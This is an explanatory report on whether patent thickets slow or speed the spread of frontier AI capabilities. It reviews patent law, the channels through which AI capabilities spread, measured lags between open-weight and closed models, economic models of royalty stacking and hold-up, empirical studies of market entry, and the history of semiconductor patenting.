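# Do patent thickets slow or accelerate the diffusion of frontier AI capabilities?

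## What a patent thicket is and how AI capabilities spread

A patent thicket is a dense set of overlapping patents, belonging to many different owners, that a firm must clear before it can sell a product. Economists have debated for at least 25 years whether thickets hold back new products, mostly in semiconductors, software and mobile phones. The same question now arises for frontier AI, meaning the strongest current AI models and the capabilities unique to them. The companies that build these models own patents, keep secrets and write restrictive contracts, any of which could in principle affect how soon a rival or the public gets the same capability.

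### Patents and the rights next to them

A patent is a right to exclude. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) explains in its general guide to patents that the owner can stop others from making, using, selling, offering for sale or importing the invention, but the patent doesn't give the owner permission to do those things. Thickets arise from this limit. Someone who patents an improvement to an existing device may still need consent from whoever holds the patent on the device, and examiners don't check for this when they grant the improvement patent. Two firms can therefore hold valid patents on one product, and each can block the other.

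A patent's claims are numbered statements that define what the inventor owns. A product infringes the patent if it falls within the wording of even one claim, whether or not its maker had heard of the patent. To obtain a patent, the inventor has to show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. US courts also do not allow patents on laws of nature or abstract ideas, which makes software harder to patent.

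A patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, provided the owner keeps paying fees, but the owner can enforce it only after the patent office grants it. Competitors cannot read most applications until they are published, 18 months after filing.

Patents are also territorial. A US patent has force only in the United States and its territories, so an owner who wants protection in Germany or China needs a patent that is valid there. USPTO's *Patents* explains that an inventor can start seeking patents in more than 158 countries with a single international application. These territorial limits matter for AI because Chinese companies release many of the strongest freely downloadable models.

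Patent offices do not enforce patents, so the owner has to sue, which in the United States means going to federal court. The owner can ask for damages (money for the infringement) and an injunction (a court order to stop using the invention). The defendant can argue that its product falls outside the patent's claims or that the office should not have granted the patent. Instead of suing, the owner can sell a license, which the USPTO's guide describes as essentially a promise not to sue. Two owners who exchange such promises have a cross-license.

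People often confuse patents with other legal protections. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it confidential. *Innovation and Intellectual Property*, from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, presents secrecy and patenting as alternative ways to protect an invention. Copyright protects expression, so it stops a rival from copying the text of a machine's manual but not from building the machine. Contract terms bind only the people who accepted them, such as customers of an AI service who agree not to train a competing model on its outputs. Of these, only a patent binds a rival who arrived at the same invention independently.

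### From one patent to a thicket

The economist Carl Shapiro gave the term "patent thicket" its modern meaning in *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (2001), which describes "a dense web of overlapping intellectual property rights" that a company must get through to bring new technology to market. Shapiro argued that because research is cumulative, each new product builds on many earlier inventions, and if each earlier inventor holds a patent, the newcomer needs permission from all of them. Chips were his leading example. He wrote that manufacturers could infringe hundreds of patents with a single product, and that companies such as IBM, Intel and Motorola found it too easy to infringe by accident when designing a microprocessor. Infringement could lead to billions of dollars in penalties or an injunction that halted production of a key product.

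The maker of an ordinary drug typically relies on one central patent, on the active compound, and perhaps a few more on how to make or use it, and usually owns or controls them all. A rival who wants to sell a copy knows whom to ask and when the central patent expires. A phone, by contrast, combines radio, battery, display, camera, chip and software inventions from a great many companies. *250,000 Patents and Counting*, published by IP.com, repeats a figure of up to 250,000 active patents on a modern smartphone. It cites no source for the number, and IP.com sells patent searches, so it has an interest in the number being large. Nor does every phone infringe every patent that touches smartphones in general. Still, even if the figure is ten times too high, a phone maker faces tens of thousands of patents where a drug maker faces a handful.

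AbbVie obtained 132 patents on its arthritis medicine Humira, most of them after 2014, and makers of competing versions settled with the company and stayed out of the US market until 2023. *250,000 Patents and Counting* calls this a thicket too. This report uses the word in Shapiro's sense, which requires many owners, but AbbVie owned all 132 patents and needed no one else's permission. The difference matters because phone makers own patents that other phone makers need and can trade licenses, while a company hoping to sell a copy of Humira had nothing to trade. Whether frontier AI looks more like the phone or the drug depends on who owns its patents and what they cover.

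### Entry, imitation and use

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to other developers and to users. Several things can spread, and one can spread without the others.

Entry happens when a firm starts to sell, or to patent, in a field where it was not active before. The definition includes patenting because economists use it to measure entry. *Technology Entry in the Presence of Patent Thickets* (Hall, Helmers and von Graevenitz, 2015) recorded the first time a British firm patented in a technology area, and found fewer first patents where thickets were denser, after allowing for how complex and how promising each area was. First patents are easy to count from patent records, but this measure leaves out companies that sell a product without ever filing for a patent, as a young AI company may well do.

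Imitation happens when a developer reproduces a capability that a rival already has. The imitator may be a newcomer or an established firm, so imitation doesn't always involve a new firm entering the market. A newcomer can also enter with a weaker, cheaper model that doesn't reproduce any frontier capability.

Public use of an AI capability can grow without a second developer acquiring it, as when more people subscribe to a closed model. Use can also shift away from the strongest models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of AI systems. None of the five was a frontier model, and most corporate work does not need one. OpenRouter is a skewed sample, since most people who use Anthropic's Claude, for instance,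 reach it some other way. Still, the ranking shows that a law that slowed imitation at the frontier might barely change what most people use, and that a law that raised the price of cheap models could change what people use without affecting the frontier.

### How capabilities travel

Publication is the most open channel. Google's researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and competitors built on it. Even an announcement without technical details helps rivals by showing them that something can be done. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released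 o1, the first "reasoning" model, several other companies followed within months, some using several times less computing power. Unlike secrecy, a patent could still restrict the use of a published method, because using it may require a license.

Researchers also spread knowledge when they talk to peers at other firms or change employers, bringing what they know about which experiments failed. Epoch AI doubts that this gives followers much of an advantage, because staff also move to the leaders, who pay more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

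Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, anyone can download and run. Recipients do not have to reconstruct anything, and the developer cannot take the model back. The UK's AI Security Institute stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that once the weights are out, people can strip the safeguards, pass copies on and run the model where nobody monitors it. Companies divide over the practice largely according to how they make money. Axios reports in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* that the chip maker Nvidia, which profits from every additional model that needs chips, leads the supporters, while Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, declined to sign the industry's letter in favor.

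Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, which raises questions of contract and secrecy more than of patents. Developers can distill DeepSeek's R1 model with only about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words), and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude. The student's size strongly affects how much capability it gains. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scores 71.5%, a distilled student with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that a follower would need several times as much computing power without distillation.

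That leaves computing power, where followers are at their greatest disadvantage. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Counting chips by destination, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI concludes that borrowed ideas and distilled outputs together probably do not make up for a tenfold gap. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months.

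If that is right, chips are the firmest limit on how quickly others can follow, and patents on AI methods could only add to that delay. Chips are also the part of the business with the longest history of patent thickets.

### How fast they spread now

The best-measured lag is between closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer, and open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each major open-weight model became available with the date a public closed model first reached the same score on a common index of tests. Several flagship releases were two to six months behind at launch: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. The current open-weight leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows until a better open model appears,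 so it had reached 93 days by December 3. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

Other general measurements are similar. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from October 2025 of about three months. The gap has therefore stayed roughly the same for a year or more, while the models on both sides have improved greatly. The gap between countries is longer. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

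The lag also depends on the skill. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, against 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April and 171 for the leading closed models, though some of these scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates don't show that the gap narrowed and then widened again, because the two groups used different tests and different models. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April.

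All these figures probably understate the true gap. Raschka compared only publicly released models, and a lab may have reached the same score months earlier with an unreleased one. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary work. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined assignments.

Still, a patent application normally stays secret for 18 months, several times as long as an open-weight model usually takes to match a closed model's score. By the time competitors can read the application, they may have reproduced the capability and moved on to the next one.

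Enforcing patents would lengthen these lags if courts stopped followers from using methods they need, or if licenses cost so much that followers gave up. It would shorten them if patents and licenses gave rivals access to knowledge that the owners would otherwise have kept secret. It would not change them if capabilities spread mostly through channels that patent owners cannot or do not care to block. Two further worries depend on which of these happens. One is that enforcement would entrench the leading firms, and the other is that it would intensify the race between them, with developers speeding up development or cutting safety work for fear that a rival will get there first.

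## How a patent thicket can delay entry, and when it does not

A patent thicket can make entering a market more expensive, slower or riskier, though it doesn't forbid entry. Economists have described several ways this happens, all of which depend on conditions that only some industries meet.

### Fees that add up

Even if a newcomer is willing to pay for every license it needs, the separate fees can add up to make its product too expensive for most buyers. This effect is known as royalty stacking.

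In a simple model, N owners each hold a patent that a product can't do without, and each sets a per-unit license fee independently. Manufacturers have no other costs, so competition keeps the product's price equal to the total of the fees. Buyers demand Q = 1 − p units at price p.

If one patent owner charges f and the others together charge F, the price is f + F and sales are 1 − f − F. That owner earns f(1 − f − F), which is highest when f = (1 − F)/2. All N owners face the same choice, so they charge the same fee and F = (N − 1)f. Substituting gives f = 1/(N + 1), so the price is N/(N + 1) and sales are 1/(N + 1).

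With ten owners, each charges 1/11, which pushes the price to 0.91 and cuts sales to 0.09. If the ten pooled their patents under one fee, the pool would maximize p(1 − p) by charging 0.5, and sales would be 0.5.

| Owners setting fees separately | Fee each charges | Price | Units sold | Owners' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (or a single pool) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.222 |
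| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.019 |

Separate licensing hurts the patent owners as well as the buyers. Ten owners acting separately earn a third of what they would earn as a pool, because an owner who raises a fee reduces sales on which the other nine also earn. The economist Augustin Cournot described the same problem in 1838 for sellers of copper and zinc, the ingredients of brass, and Shapiro's 2001 paper applied it to patents.

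The model relies on strong assumptions. If a manufacturer could swap one patented method for another, the two owners would compete and their fees would fall. If owners charged a lump sum, the cost of entering would rise but the cost of each extra unit would not. Two manufacturers that need each other's patents can license them to each other for free, which removes the royalty stack between them, but a newcomer with no patents to exchange would still face it. Economists still dispute how closely real royalties match the model, especially for phones.

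### Demands that come after the investment

The timing of a claim matters as well as the number of claimants. Hold-up happens when a user has already invested in an invention and can't easily switch, so the patent owner demands more than the invention is worth. Mark Lemley and Carl Shapiro set out the theory in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (2007).

Suppose a patented feature makes a device worth $1 more than the best unpatented alternative would, and the maker expects to sell 10 million devices. A court has an even chance of upholding the patent. While the device is still being designed, the maker would pay at most $10 million for a patent certain to be upheld, and so about $5 million for this one.

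A year later the device is on sale. If the maker loses in court and the judge grants an injunction, it gives up the $10 million feature, spends $30 million on a redesign and loses $60 million in profit while it has nothing to sell. With an even chance of losing that $100 million, the maker would be willing to pay up to $50 million to avoid the risk. The patent owner can now ask ten times as much for the same invention as it could a year earlier, even if the maker had never heard of the patent when it chose the design.

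A firm often can't find out before a launch which patents are valid. *Entry and Patenting in the Software Industry* (Cockburn and MacGarvie, 2010) cites an estimate by Lemley and Shapiro that only 0.1% of patents go to trial, and that courts find half of those invalid. If a firm checks thousands of patents before a launch, courts will have examined few of them.

A patent holder can hold up a company only if switching away from the patented feature is expensive and the threat to stop sales is credible. The risk is small for a developer who can replace the feature in next month's software update, and much larger for a manufacturer that has built a production line around it. The threat is also weaker if courts award money instead of an injunction, and US courts have not granted injunctions automatically since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*.

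### Deals that fall through

Writing about biomedical research in 1998, Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned that a resource with too many owners can go unused because any one of them can block it. If a newcomer needs ten licenses and each negotiation independently has a 95% chance of success, it has about a 60% chance of getting all ten. With thirty licenses, the chance falls to about 21%.

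Even a single negotiation can fail when both sides could gain from a deal. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, attribute this to what the patent owner doesn't know. Their model can be illustrated with hypothetical numbers. A developer can build an improvement on a patented technology for $100 million, and the improvement will be worth either $120 million or $180 million. The developer knows which, but the owner doesn't and can make only one offer.

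The developer would accept a fee of $20 million in either case, but a fee of $80 million only if the improvement is worth $180 million. If the two values are equally likely, the patent owner expects $40 million from the high fee and $20 million from the low one, so it asks for $80 million. The developer then refuses half the time, and a worthwhile improvement is not built.

Without the original patent, two developers are free to build. If both do, each has only an even chance of winning the patent on the improvement, and neither can expect to recover its $100 million. Each therefore sometimes holds back in case the other builds. With these numbers, at least one of them builds 77% of the time, compared with 50% when the original patent is in place.

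The result reverses if only one improvement in five is worth $180 million. The high fee then brings in $16 million on average, so the owner asks for $20 million instead. The developer always accepts, and the improvement always appears, compared with 64% of the time without the patent. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether patents block later work, because the answer depends on how much the owner knows and how badly developers would otherwise interfere with each other.

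### A portfolio as the ticket in

Manufacturers with large patent holdings rarely pay full price for each other's patents. They cross-license, or they leave each other alone because each could countersue. A newcomer that wants the same terms needs patents of its own, and *A Study of Patent Thickets* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2013) treats that expense as a sunk cost of entry, which a firm can't recover if it leaves. Most patents in such a portfolio protect nothing that anyone would want to buy, but a large number of them is useful in bargaining. Semiconductor makers have collected them on a very large scale.

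According to the 2013 report, in some complex fields it became cheaper for a firm to obtain more patents at the European Patent Office (EPO) than to contest a rival's weak one. The extra applications left examiners less time for each, so more weak patents were granted, which gave every firm another reason to file. A thicket can grow this way even if no firm intends to exclude newcomers.

A change in American law helps test how much patenting is defensive. In 2012 the America Invents Act created the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which lets a firm challenge a patent without a full court trial. *Innovating on a Legal Minefield* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the act as a drop in the risk of litigation. It finds that firms in IT-related industries responded by filing fewer patents, especially on software and in technologies where they were already established. They also bought more patents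 from others, particularly in fields that were new to them. That fits the idea that many of the patents they didn't file would have been defensive. But the board also made every patent easier to cancel, so firms may have filed fewer because each patent was worth less.

A patent portfolio gives little protection against a non-practicing entity, which earns its money by licensing or suing and makes no product to countersue over. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that a patent held by such an entity is six times as likely as the average patent to be litigated.

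### How patents can speed things up

Patents also help a technology spread, because an applicant must describe the invention well enough for others to use it, which an inventor relying on secrecy doesn't have to do. This requirement does not guarantee that rivals learn much from the descriptions, and the 18-month delay before publication matters more in fast-moving fields.

Patents also make it safer to sell an idea. An inventor without a factory has to show the idea to a manufacturer to get paid for it, and without legal protection the manufacturer could use it without paying. A patent lets the inventor show the idea and still charge for it, so technology can reach firms that didn't invent it. The legal scholar Edmund Kitch went further in 1977, arguing that the owner of a basic patent can coordinate everyone who wants to improve on it, much as the owner does in the one-in-five case above.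 Jerry Green and Suzanne Scotchmer showed in 1995 that if the two sides can bargain efficiently, an earlier patent need not stop any worthwhile improvement.

*Patents, Thickets, and the Financing of Early-Stage Firms* (Cockburn and MacGarvie, 2009) points out that patents can also strengthen a newcomer's position against established firms and help it enter a market through licensing. Another study, by Cockburn and Stefan Wagner, found that internet companies that had filed for patents were more likely to survive the collapse of the dot-com bubble. Yet the 2009 paper also found that software start-ups in heavily patented markets got their first funding later than start-ups elsewhere. Because a newcomer's own patents can help it while other companies' patents hinder it, data are needed to determine the net effect.

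### First patents by British firms

The broadest test, a study of British firms' first patents by Hall and colleagues, separates three forces that usually occur together. Technological opportunity is the number of promising lines of research in a field. Complexity is the number of separately patentable pieces in each line, perhaps one for a new chemical and a great many for a phone. Hold-up potential is the risk that several firms' patents block one another.

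In one model of patent thickets, firms keep entering a field until the next entrant would only break even. Opportunity attracts entry because more lines of research mean fewer rivals on each. Complexity also attracts entry because two firms are less likely to spend money on the same part of a technology when it has more patentable parts. Hold-up deters entry by raising firms' legal costs.

They measured opportunity by the number of patent applications in a field and the growth in its patents' references to scientific papers. They measured complexity by the share of possible citations among the field's American patents that actually exist.

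The thicket measure is the number of "triples" in a field divided by the number of patents in that field. A triple is a group of three firms in which each can block the other two. When the EPO assesses an application, it lists older patents that threaten the new claims. Two firms can block each other if each has patents that threaten the other's applications.

The densest fields from 2002 to 2009 were digital communication, with 447 triples per 1,000 patents, telecommunications (434) and semiconductors (406). Computer technology had 362, biotechnology 11, and IT methods for management 4. Pharmaceuticals had 213, but most drugs depend on only a few patents, so the measure probably picks up some rivalry that isn't a thicket in Shapiro's sense.

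Hall and colleagues studied 20,384 firms. About half had applied for patents, and the rest were firms of similar industry, size and age that had not. Over eight years, there were 10,665 cases in which a firm patented for the first time in one of 34 technology areas. A 1% denser thicket was associated with a yearly chance of entry about 0.14% lower, or 0.10% lower after controlling for patents the firm already held in other areas.

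Those numbers are small, but density varies a hundredfold between fields. A one-standard-deviation rise in density, a typical difference between fields, is associated with a 20% lower chance of entry. The average chance that a firm would enter any given area was only about 1.5%, so a 20% drop would lower it to roughly 1.2%. A one-standard-deviation rise in complexity is associated with a 32% higher chance of entry.

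The thicket effect was about the same for firms of every size, contrary to a common view that small firms suffer more. Excluding large firms or all of telecommunications barely changed it. The complexity result was more fragile. Adding back combinations of industry and technology in which British firms never patent eliminated it and increased the thicket effect to 0.18%. The 2021 journal version by Hall and colleagues reaches the same conclusions.

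The study misses firms that sell without patenting. It also can't show that having fewer entrants is harmful, since some newcomers mainly take customers from existing firms. The authors acknowledge this second limit but still suspect a loss, because they expect the most original ideas to come from outsiders.

### New firms in software markets

Cockburn and MacGarvie used a commercial directory of technology companies to track which firms entered 27 software product markets, from tax preparation to speech technology, and identified the US patents relevant to each. The average market had 156 firms and about 2,400 relevant patents, which cited patents held by about 600 owners. A newcomer needs licenses to nowhere near all of these patents, but it still has to work out which ones it does need.

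A 1% increase in the number of patents went with 0.8% fewer entrants when patent quality, measured by how often later patents cite a patent, was held constant. Without this adjustment, the figure was only about 0.2% before US law strengthened software patents and about 0.3% afterwards. In practice, average quality tends to fall when many new patents are added.

Those legal changes are the best part of the design because they strengthened patents in different markets at different times, while the inventions behind the patents stayed the same. Until 1996, lawyers generally understood US patents to cover software only when it ran a factory or some other physical process. New patent office guidelines that year opened the way for most other software, and a 1998 court decision, *State Street*, did the same for financial and business software. Firms couldn't respond quickly to these changes because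 the average application took 2.8 years to get through the patent office.

After the change, each 1% increase in patents reduced the number of entrants to a market by a further 0.1%. For specialized firms less than ten years old, the further reduction was about 0.3%. These estimates come closer to measuring a causal effect than the headline 0.8%, and they are much smaller.

Firms that had applied for relevant patents of their own were two to three times as likely to enter a market. This difference overstates the support for the ticket theory, because able firms are more likely both to patent and to enter. Adjusting for this reduced the advantage to about 45%. The advantage also did not grow when the law made patents stronger, although it should have if the patents had worked mainly as legal shields.

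Only 30% of entrants held a patent in any field by 2006. The industry grew despite the thickets, with the average market going from 74 firms in 1994 to 202 in 2004. If the estimates are right, it would have grown faster with fewer patents.

In an earlier version of the study, Cockburn and MacGarvie estimated how the number of entrants would change if everyone, newcomers included, had 10% more patents. Their estimates ranged from a 5% fall to a 3.5% rise, with wide margins of error. Extra patents for incumbents and extra patents for newcomers have opposite effects on entry, and the researchers couldn't tell from the data which effect was stronger.

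### When judges strike a patent down

All of these comparisons have the same problem, which is that valuable technologies attract both patents and rivals. Galasso and Schankerman avoided it by studying decisions of the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from across the country. A computer assigns three judges to each case more or less at random, and one judge voted to invalidate patents in 24% of cases while another did so in 76%. Whether a patent survives therefore depends partly on the judges assigned, and their assignment is unrelated to how promising the technology is.

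The study covered 1,357 court decisions from 1983 to 2008, 39% of which invalidated at least part of the patent. It measured how often other firms' later patents cited each disputed patent. Applicants must cite a relevant earlier patent even after a court has invalidated it, so the count still tracks work that builds on the invention. Invalidation raised citations by about 50% over the next five years. The increase began only after two years, which makes new research a more likely explanation than publicity from the court case.

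Most of that average came from a few fields. Invalidation raised later citations by 178% in computers and communications, 203% in electronics, and 320% in medical instruments and biotechnology. It had no measurable effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical engineering. The effect was large in fields where patents are spread over many owners and close to zero where a few owners hold a big share. (When the authors analyzed each field on its own, with far fewer cases, the electronics result disappeared into the noise.)

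The whole effect came from patents owned by large firms, and the newcomers who then built on them were mostly small. This would fit with small developers being the ones who can't get a license on workable terms.

These are contested, valuable patents, which, according to the paper, are more likely than most to show blocking. Even so, the effect was indistinguishable from zero for most of them. Each case removed only one patent from a thicket, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of clearing a whole field. It also cannot show whether the inventor would have done the original work without a patent.

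Gene patents provide the clearest null result. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams compared human genes in successful US patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also estimated the effect using differences in leniency among patent examiners. With both methods, they found that gene patents had no sizable effect on later research or product development. Comparing patented with unpatented genes would have been misleading, because the patented genes were already more valuable before they were patented.

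By contrast, Williams had earlier studied Celera, a company that raced the public project to sequence the human genome. Celera restricted access to its data, mainly through contracts, and those restrictions reduced later research and products by 20% to 30%. Both results can hold if blocking depends on how an owner controls access and enforces its rights, rather than on whether a right exists. The gene patent study is harder to reconcile with the large effect that Galasso and Schankerman found in medical instruments and biotechnology. The difference may be due to the patents studied, since all of Galasso and Schankerman's had reached an appeals court and most gene patents never did.

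### Are thickets only a symptom of progress?

Some economists and lawyers think that studies like these treat dense patent thickets, such as the one in telecommunications, as a problem when they are a sign of a healthy industry. Fast-moving fields offer many openings, so many firms invent and many of them patent, and their patents overlap because their products do. Hall and colleagues attribute this argument to Teece, Sherry and Grindley (2014), and a related one about smartphones to Lewis and Mott's *The Sky Is Not Falling* (2013).

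The argument is right that thickets form in innovative industries. Semiconductors, telecommunications and computing have some of the densest thickets in the British data, and according to the 2013 report, industries with thickets are necessarily innovative. But a field can draw many newcomers and still lose some to its thicket, so the British study measured opportunity and complexity separately from thicket density. Both were associated with more entry, though among fields with similar opportunity and complexity, those with more triples had less entry. Complexity and thicket density were also almost uncorrelated (−0.001), so the thicket measure isn't just another measure of complexity.

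These controls are imperfect, though, because patent counts and references to scientific papers are only rough measures of how promising a field is. A field may also have other features that both produce triples and keep newcomers out, such as high capital costs. If only a few large firms can afford to compete, their patents will often conflict, and small firms will stay out because they can't afford a factory, regardless of the patents. The British estimates adjust for each firm's size and industry, but not for what it costs to compete in each technology.

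The court cases are less exposed to this problem, because striking down a patent doesn't lower the cost of building a factory. They suggest that patents do block firms in computing, mainly small firms blocked by large ones, but they measure later patenting rather than sales. The best evidence on market entry is still the legal changes in the software study, which suggest a modest effect.

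## Semiconductors: licensing, portfolios and who could enter

The chip industry has a much longer record than the software study, which followed new firms for about a decade. The industry's biggest patent owners went from licensing almost anyone cheaply to suing for royalties, and national industries caught up with the foreign companies that owned the patents. Chipmakers are also unusually exposed to hold-up because their factories cost so much.

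### Cheap licenses

In 1947 researchers at Bell Labs, part of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor, the electronic switch that makes up every modern chip. From 1952 AT&T licensed it to nearly any company that wanted it, for a $25,000 advance on a small royalty. Engineers from the licensed firms attended a course at Bell Labs and nicknamed its printed proceedings "Mother Bell's Cookbook". Texas Instruments, then known mainly for oil-exploration equipment, bought a license, and so did the small Tokyo firm that later became Sony. By 1955 Texas Instruments had supplied the transistors for the first pocket radio, and the Tokyo firm was selling its own transistor radio.

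AT&T had legal reasons to license its patents generously. The US government had sued it in 1949 for shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. AT&T was not broken up, but it had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents held by others. After the decree, inventions that built on Bell's patents rose by 17% relative to the comparison group, and most of the increase came from young and small companies. The gain lasted, but the study found it only outside telecommunications. AT&T's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from AT&T's own factory, so a rival that could use the patents for free had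 almost nobody to sell to.

The 17% is much smaller than the 50% that Galasso and Schankerman found when courts invalidated patents, probably because the decree covered every patent Bell owned, including thousands that no one was disputing. The decree also probably changed less for chipmakers than for other firms, since chipmakers had already been able to buy transistor licenses at a modest price for four years.

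The next big invention, the integrated circuit, put many components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild applied for patents on it within months of each other in 1959. Successive rulings favored Noyce, then Kilby, then Noyce again, and the dispute ended only in 1970, when the Supreme Court declined to hear Kilby's appeal. By then the result hardly mattered to other manufacturers, because the two companies had agreed in 1966 to license each other and to sell licenses to other firms.

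### Stronger courts and bigger portfolios

In 1982 Congress created the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which made patents much riskier to ignore. The new court read patents broadly and made them harder to invalidate. It also let large damages stand and was more willing than earlier courts to stop production before a trial. Texas Instruments sued a group of Asian chipmakers in 1986, and its success allowed it to charge other companies more for licenses. AT&T, IBM and Motorola began enforcing their own patents at about the same time, including against smaller firms.

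Chip executives also watched Polaroid's patent suit drive Kodak out of instant cameras in 1986 and eventually cost Kodak almost $1 billion. According to *The patent paradox revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001), manufacturers had until then expected that the worst consequence of infringement would be paying royalties late. After the case, infringement could force them to close a factory, and one executive estimated that losing a single week of production would cost millions of dollars.

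The paradox in their title is that chip companies patented more even though they did not think patents protected their research very well. In surveys from 1983 and 1994, the industry's research managers ranked patents among the least effective ways to profit from an invention, behind secrecy, manufacturing skill and being first to market. Yet the industry's patents per million dollars of research spending doubled between 1982 and 1992, from about 0.3 to 0.6, while the ratio for American manufacturing as a whole barely changed.

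Hall and Ziedonis interviewed patent managers and executives at seven firms, then analyzed 95 publicly traded US chip companies from 1979 to 1995. They estimated how many patents a firm would apply for, given its research spending, number of employees, and the value of its plant and equipment. The results for 34 established firms show how the motive for patenting changed.

| Expected change in a firm's patents | 1979–83 | 1984–88 | 1989–93 |
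|---|---|---|---|
| With 1% more research spending per employee | +0.46% | +0.53% | +0.04% |
| With 1% more plant and equipment per employee | −0.03% | +0.13% | +0.57% |

In the first period, firms that did more research had more patents, and factory size made no difference. By the third period the pattern had reversed. Firms also had more to lose if a patent dispute shut down a factory. A leading factory cost about $100 million in the early 1980s and stayed useful for ten years. By the mid-1990s it cost over $1 billion and stayed useful for little more than five.

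Most of the extra patents covered inventions the companies already had. One manufacturer went from about 100 applications in 1993 to more than 650 in 1996 on a fairly stable research budget. A manager there said the firm had "a lot of patentable inventions sitting around" and had never bothered to file applications for them. Patents are so hard to value that some negotiators just counted them. Texas Instruments had patented two to three times as much as comparable firms, but its lead shrank to 92% as the others increased their patenting.

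This defensive patenting made entry harder for newcomers that wanted to run their own factories. One industry executive guessed that a new manufacturer would have to spend $100 million to $200 million on licenses for basic manufacturing principles, and would learn nothing useful in return. That would add 10% to 20% to the price of a $1 billion factory, though the price of the factory itself was still the larger obstacle.

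Newcomers that only designed chips had a very different experience. Few entered before 1986, but their number then climbed steeply. Those that started after 1982 applied for almost five times as many patents as otherwise similar firms. They told the interviewers that they needed patents to raise money from investors and to hold on to niche markets. They also had no factory that a court could shut down. Nvidia, which started in 1993 and now dominates AI chips, is a design-only firm.

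These design firms could exist only because other companies were willing to make their chips and a standard manufacturing process made it easier to separate design from production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that pioneered making chips solely for others, opened in 1987. Hall and Ziedonis acknowledge both conditions and claim only that stronger patents may have helped.

Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner had instead attributed the wider American patent boom to companies managing research better. Hall and Ziedonis found little sign of this in their interviews, where managers described changes in how they handled patents, not in how they ran laboratories. But if firms were patenting more of their marginal inventions, the average patent should have become less valuable, and the evidence for that is weak. Semiconductor patents received 1.5 times as many citations as the average manufacturing patent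 in the early 1980s and 1.4 times as many by the end of the decade.

A bigger limitation is that the new court affected every American chip firm at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The sample also excludes IBM, Motorola and all foreign companies. It includes only firms that reached the stock market, so it would miss a start-up that gave up because of licensing costs.

### One owner or a thousand

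Suppose a company plans a $1 billion factory and finds 1,000 patents it might infringe. If one firm owns them all, the company can negotiate before it builds, and the two sides need to value only the best few. If 1,000 different people own them, negotiating in advance would take too long and cost too much. The company will probably build first and collect its own patents to use when somebody complains.

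Ziedonis (2004), in *Don't Fence Me In*, tested this on 67 American chip firms between 1980 and 1994. She traced by hand 82,350 citations from the firms' patents to the more than 6,000 owners of the older patents they cited. For each firm, she then measured how scattered that ownership was, using one minus the sum of the squares of each owner's share. This equals 0 if a single owner holds everything, 0.8 if five owners hold equal shares, and 0.99 if a hundred do. The median was 0.79.

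Firms with expensive factories patented more than other firms only when this index was above about 0.75, which corresponds to four equal owners. Companies with much more plant per employee than average responded to scattered ownership more than five times as strongly as average companies. The effect grew after 1985, once firms had seen what the courts would do. It remained when Ziedonis adjusted for the pace of technological change, using inventions patented in the United States, Germany and Japan.

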